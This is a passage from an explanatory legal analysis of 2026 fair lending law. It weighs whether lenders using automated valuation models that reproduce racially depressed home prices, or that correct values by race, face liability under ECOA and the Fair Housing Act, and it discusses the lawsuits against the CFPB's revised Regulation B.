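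On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn parts of the new Regulation B, including the part that ends the effects test. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling by early December. *Loper Bright* could hurt the CFPB in the second, because it lets courts reject the agency's new reading of ECOA as freely as its old one.

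### Appraisal challenges under the ROAD to Housing Act

Congress addressed borrowers' challenges to appraisals after HUD had dropped its policy on them. Section 704 of the ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026, covers these challenges and requires a study of a public appraisal database.

A challenge works best against an error the borrower can document. Suppose an appraiser values the Oak Street house at $245,000 after overlooking two similar houses on the same street that each sold for $255,000. The borrower can point to those sales, and the appraiser may raise the value by $10,000. But the borrower can't use them to show that the house would be worth $300,000 without discrimination. If the borrower points to Elm Street instead, the appraiser can answer that buyers pay less on Oak Street.

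An AVM's valuation is harder to challenge than an appraisal because no appraiser can reconsider it. Regulation B generally requires lenders to give applicants a copy of any written valuation for a first mortgage, including one from an AVM, but it doesn't require them to disclose how the model works. When the six agencies wrote the AVM rule, a commenter asked that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also show borrowers the valuations behind appraisal waivers. The agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope.

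A public database of appraisals would help researchers determine whether appraisers add a markdown of their own in minority neighborhoods, and would let independent groups test AVMs against a second source. Commenters on the AVM rule asked for similar data to be released. But researchers could not use the database to tell how much discrimination has lowered sale prices.

### Can a model that matches biased prices break the law?

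Suppose discrimination explains the whole gap between the two houses. The price-matching model values the Oak Street house at $255,000 and the Elm Street house at $300,000. If a lender caps loans at 80% of value, the Oak Street owner can refinance for up to $204,000 and the Elm Street owner for up to $240,000. No court appears to have decided whether a lender may use such a model.

A claim of disparate treatment would be hard to win. The model has no field for race, and its developer treated every sale the same way. The developer may know that the location variable carries a racial discount, but in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that acting despite a known harm to a group is different from acting because of that harm.

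The owner could reply that a lender shouldn't be excused because the prejudice is other people's. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida court had taken a child away from a white mother because she married a Black man and the child might face social stigma. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the law can't give effect to private biases. Courts have similarly refused to let employers discriminate because their customers prefer it. But the Florida court and those employers had openly considered race or sex, whereas a lender using an AVM considers a price, which buyers arrived at for many reasons.

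Disparate impact fits the facts better, because the owner wouldn't have to prove intent. At the first step, the owner would argue that the lender's choice of model reduces the credit available in Black neighborhoods. The lender would answer that buyers caused the gap and the model only reflects it, so the owner hasn't met the 2015 decision's requirement to identify a policy that caused the harm.

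That answer is not decisive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that gave rise to the effects test, Black applicants did worse on an employer's tests partly because they had attended inferior segregated schools. The employer had not created those schools, but the Court still held it responsible for using tests that had no proven connection to the job.

The lender's position is much stronger at the second step. Duke Power couldn't show that its tests predicted job performance, but the market price does predict what a lender would recover by selling the house. Suppose the lender makes a $240,000 loan on the Oak Street house, 80% of $300,000, and later forecloses. If foreclosure lowers the price by 20%, from $255,000 to $204,000, the lender is $36,000 short. Few courts would deny that avoiding such a loss is a legitimate interest.

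The owner would then need to propose an alternative that protects the lender just as well. Raising the valuation would not, unless someone else guaranteed the extra loan. A court might consider a wider search for comparable sales, but if that raised the estimate above the likely sale price, the lender would object that it was less protected. The claim would probably fail at this step.

Another obstacle is a Fair Housing Act exemption that lets people in the business of furnishing appraisals consider factors other than race and the other protected traits. In the 2015 decision, the Supreme Court gave the example of an appraiser who considers a neighborhood's schools, and concluded that Congress had ruled out disparate impact liability in such cases. An AVM vendor could claim the same protection and argue that past prices are a factor other than race. The owner would reply that prices lowered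 by racial prejudice are not such a factor. It is also uncertain whether the exemption covers software, or a lender that uses someone else's valuation to decide on a loan.

An owner has a better case when the model undervalues homes relative to their market prices. If the AVM valued the Oak Street house at $245,000, the owner could borrow only $196,000, or $8,000 less than the market price would support. The lender has no legitimate interest in that error, and a more accurate model is an obvious alternative. Disparate impact law is therefore most useful against errors that an accuracy test can already detect.

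The owner could also claim that the model perpetuates segregation, because low valuations prevent people on Oak Street from getting credit to repair their homes or move. This claim doesn't require comparing individual loans, but it does require evidence that the lender's model, and not the prices or other lenders, keeps the neighborhood segregated.

Even establishing that discrimination caused the gap would be hard in practice. In the Connolly and Mott case, evidence of higher appraisals in white neighborhoods was not enough to show discrimination.

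### Would correcting values by race be disparate treatment?

A lender that raised valuations according to a neighborhood's racial makeup would probably take a greater legal risk than one that matched market prices. Suppose two houses each sell for $255,000. The lender raises the value of the one on Oak Street to $300,000 because its neighborhood is mostly Black, and leaves the other, in a mostly white neighborhood, at $255,000. The Oak Street owner can then borrow up to $240,000, and the other owner only $204,000. If the second owner sued, the lender would have to admit that the difference depended on the race of the neighbors.

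According to Romero, the Mortgage Bankers Association holds that both federal statutes bar creditors from considering race in a credit decision. On that basis, it complains that the safest way to avoid disparate impact liability in New Jersey is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

There are reasonable arguments for the correction. It is meant to remove an effect of race from the data. Appraisers already adjust comparable sales for special financing and seller concessions, and Zillow leaves out foreclosures, because these would distort the estimate. If prejudice lowered a price by $45,000, adding that amount back arguably treats the Oak Street owner as buyers should have. The correction also applies to every owner on the street, regardless of race.

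This defense depends on the correction being the right size. If part of the $45,000 is due to flood risk, the lender is giving Oak Street owners an advantage because of their neighbors' race, and sales data can't show how much is due to flood risk. ECOA also covers the race of neighborhood residents, which weakens the argument that the correction ignores each owner's own race.

Employment law suggests how a court might reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores by race. Neither lending statute has an equivalent clause, so a lender could argue that Congress left such adjustments legal, but a court might decide that the general ban on discrimination already prohibits them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled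 that an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

A lender would have trouble meeting the *Ricci* standard, because a disparate impact claim against a price-matching model would probably fail. Under the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, no such liability exists, so a lender could not use it to justify a correction. By narrowing disparate impact, the agency has also made voluntary corrections harder to defend.

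The CFPB has also restricted a long-standing exception to ECOA. Special purpose credit programs let lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise have trouble getting credit, and some lenders used race to decide who was eligible. Since July 21, 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. The CFPB reasons that such programs discriminate against everyone who doesn't qualify.

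Federal regulators issued guidance against the programs in late August, after some banks had already ended theirs, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026). A bank could therefore no longer use race to offer Oak Street owners cheaper credit instead of higher valuations. The October lawsuit also challenges this restriction.

The Constitution limits a government's power to award grants by race. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a plan that reserved city contracting money for minority-owned businesses. It held that a city needs evidence of specific discrimination, not just a general history of discrimination in society. Estimates of the racial discount in home prices vary widely, so a grant program based on them would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A program limited to homes with proven individual harm,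 such as a documented refusal of credit, would be easier to defend but would reach far fewer owners.

Race-neutral measures are legally safer. In the 2015 decision the Supreme Court encouraged race-neutral remedies, and the CFPB still allows credit programs that target areas or income levels. A lender could add data on property condition, use the same rule everywhere for choosing comparable sales, or offer repair loans in any area with low home values.

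Even these measures carry some risk if a lender adopts them mainly to help one racial group. The CFPB's new commentary on proxies applies to neutral criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A lender that removed location from its AVM to raise values in Black neighborhoods might fit that description. It would have a better defense for adding condition data to make estimates more accurate, even if the change also helped the same neighborhoods.

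Testing a model by race is different from setting values by race, because a test alone changes no one's loan. Publishing an estimate of the discrimination-free price doesn't change anyone's loan either, as long as loans depend only on the market value.
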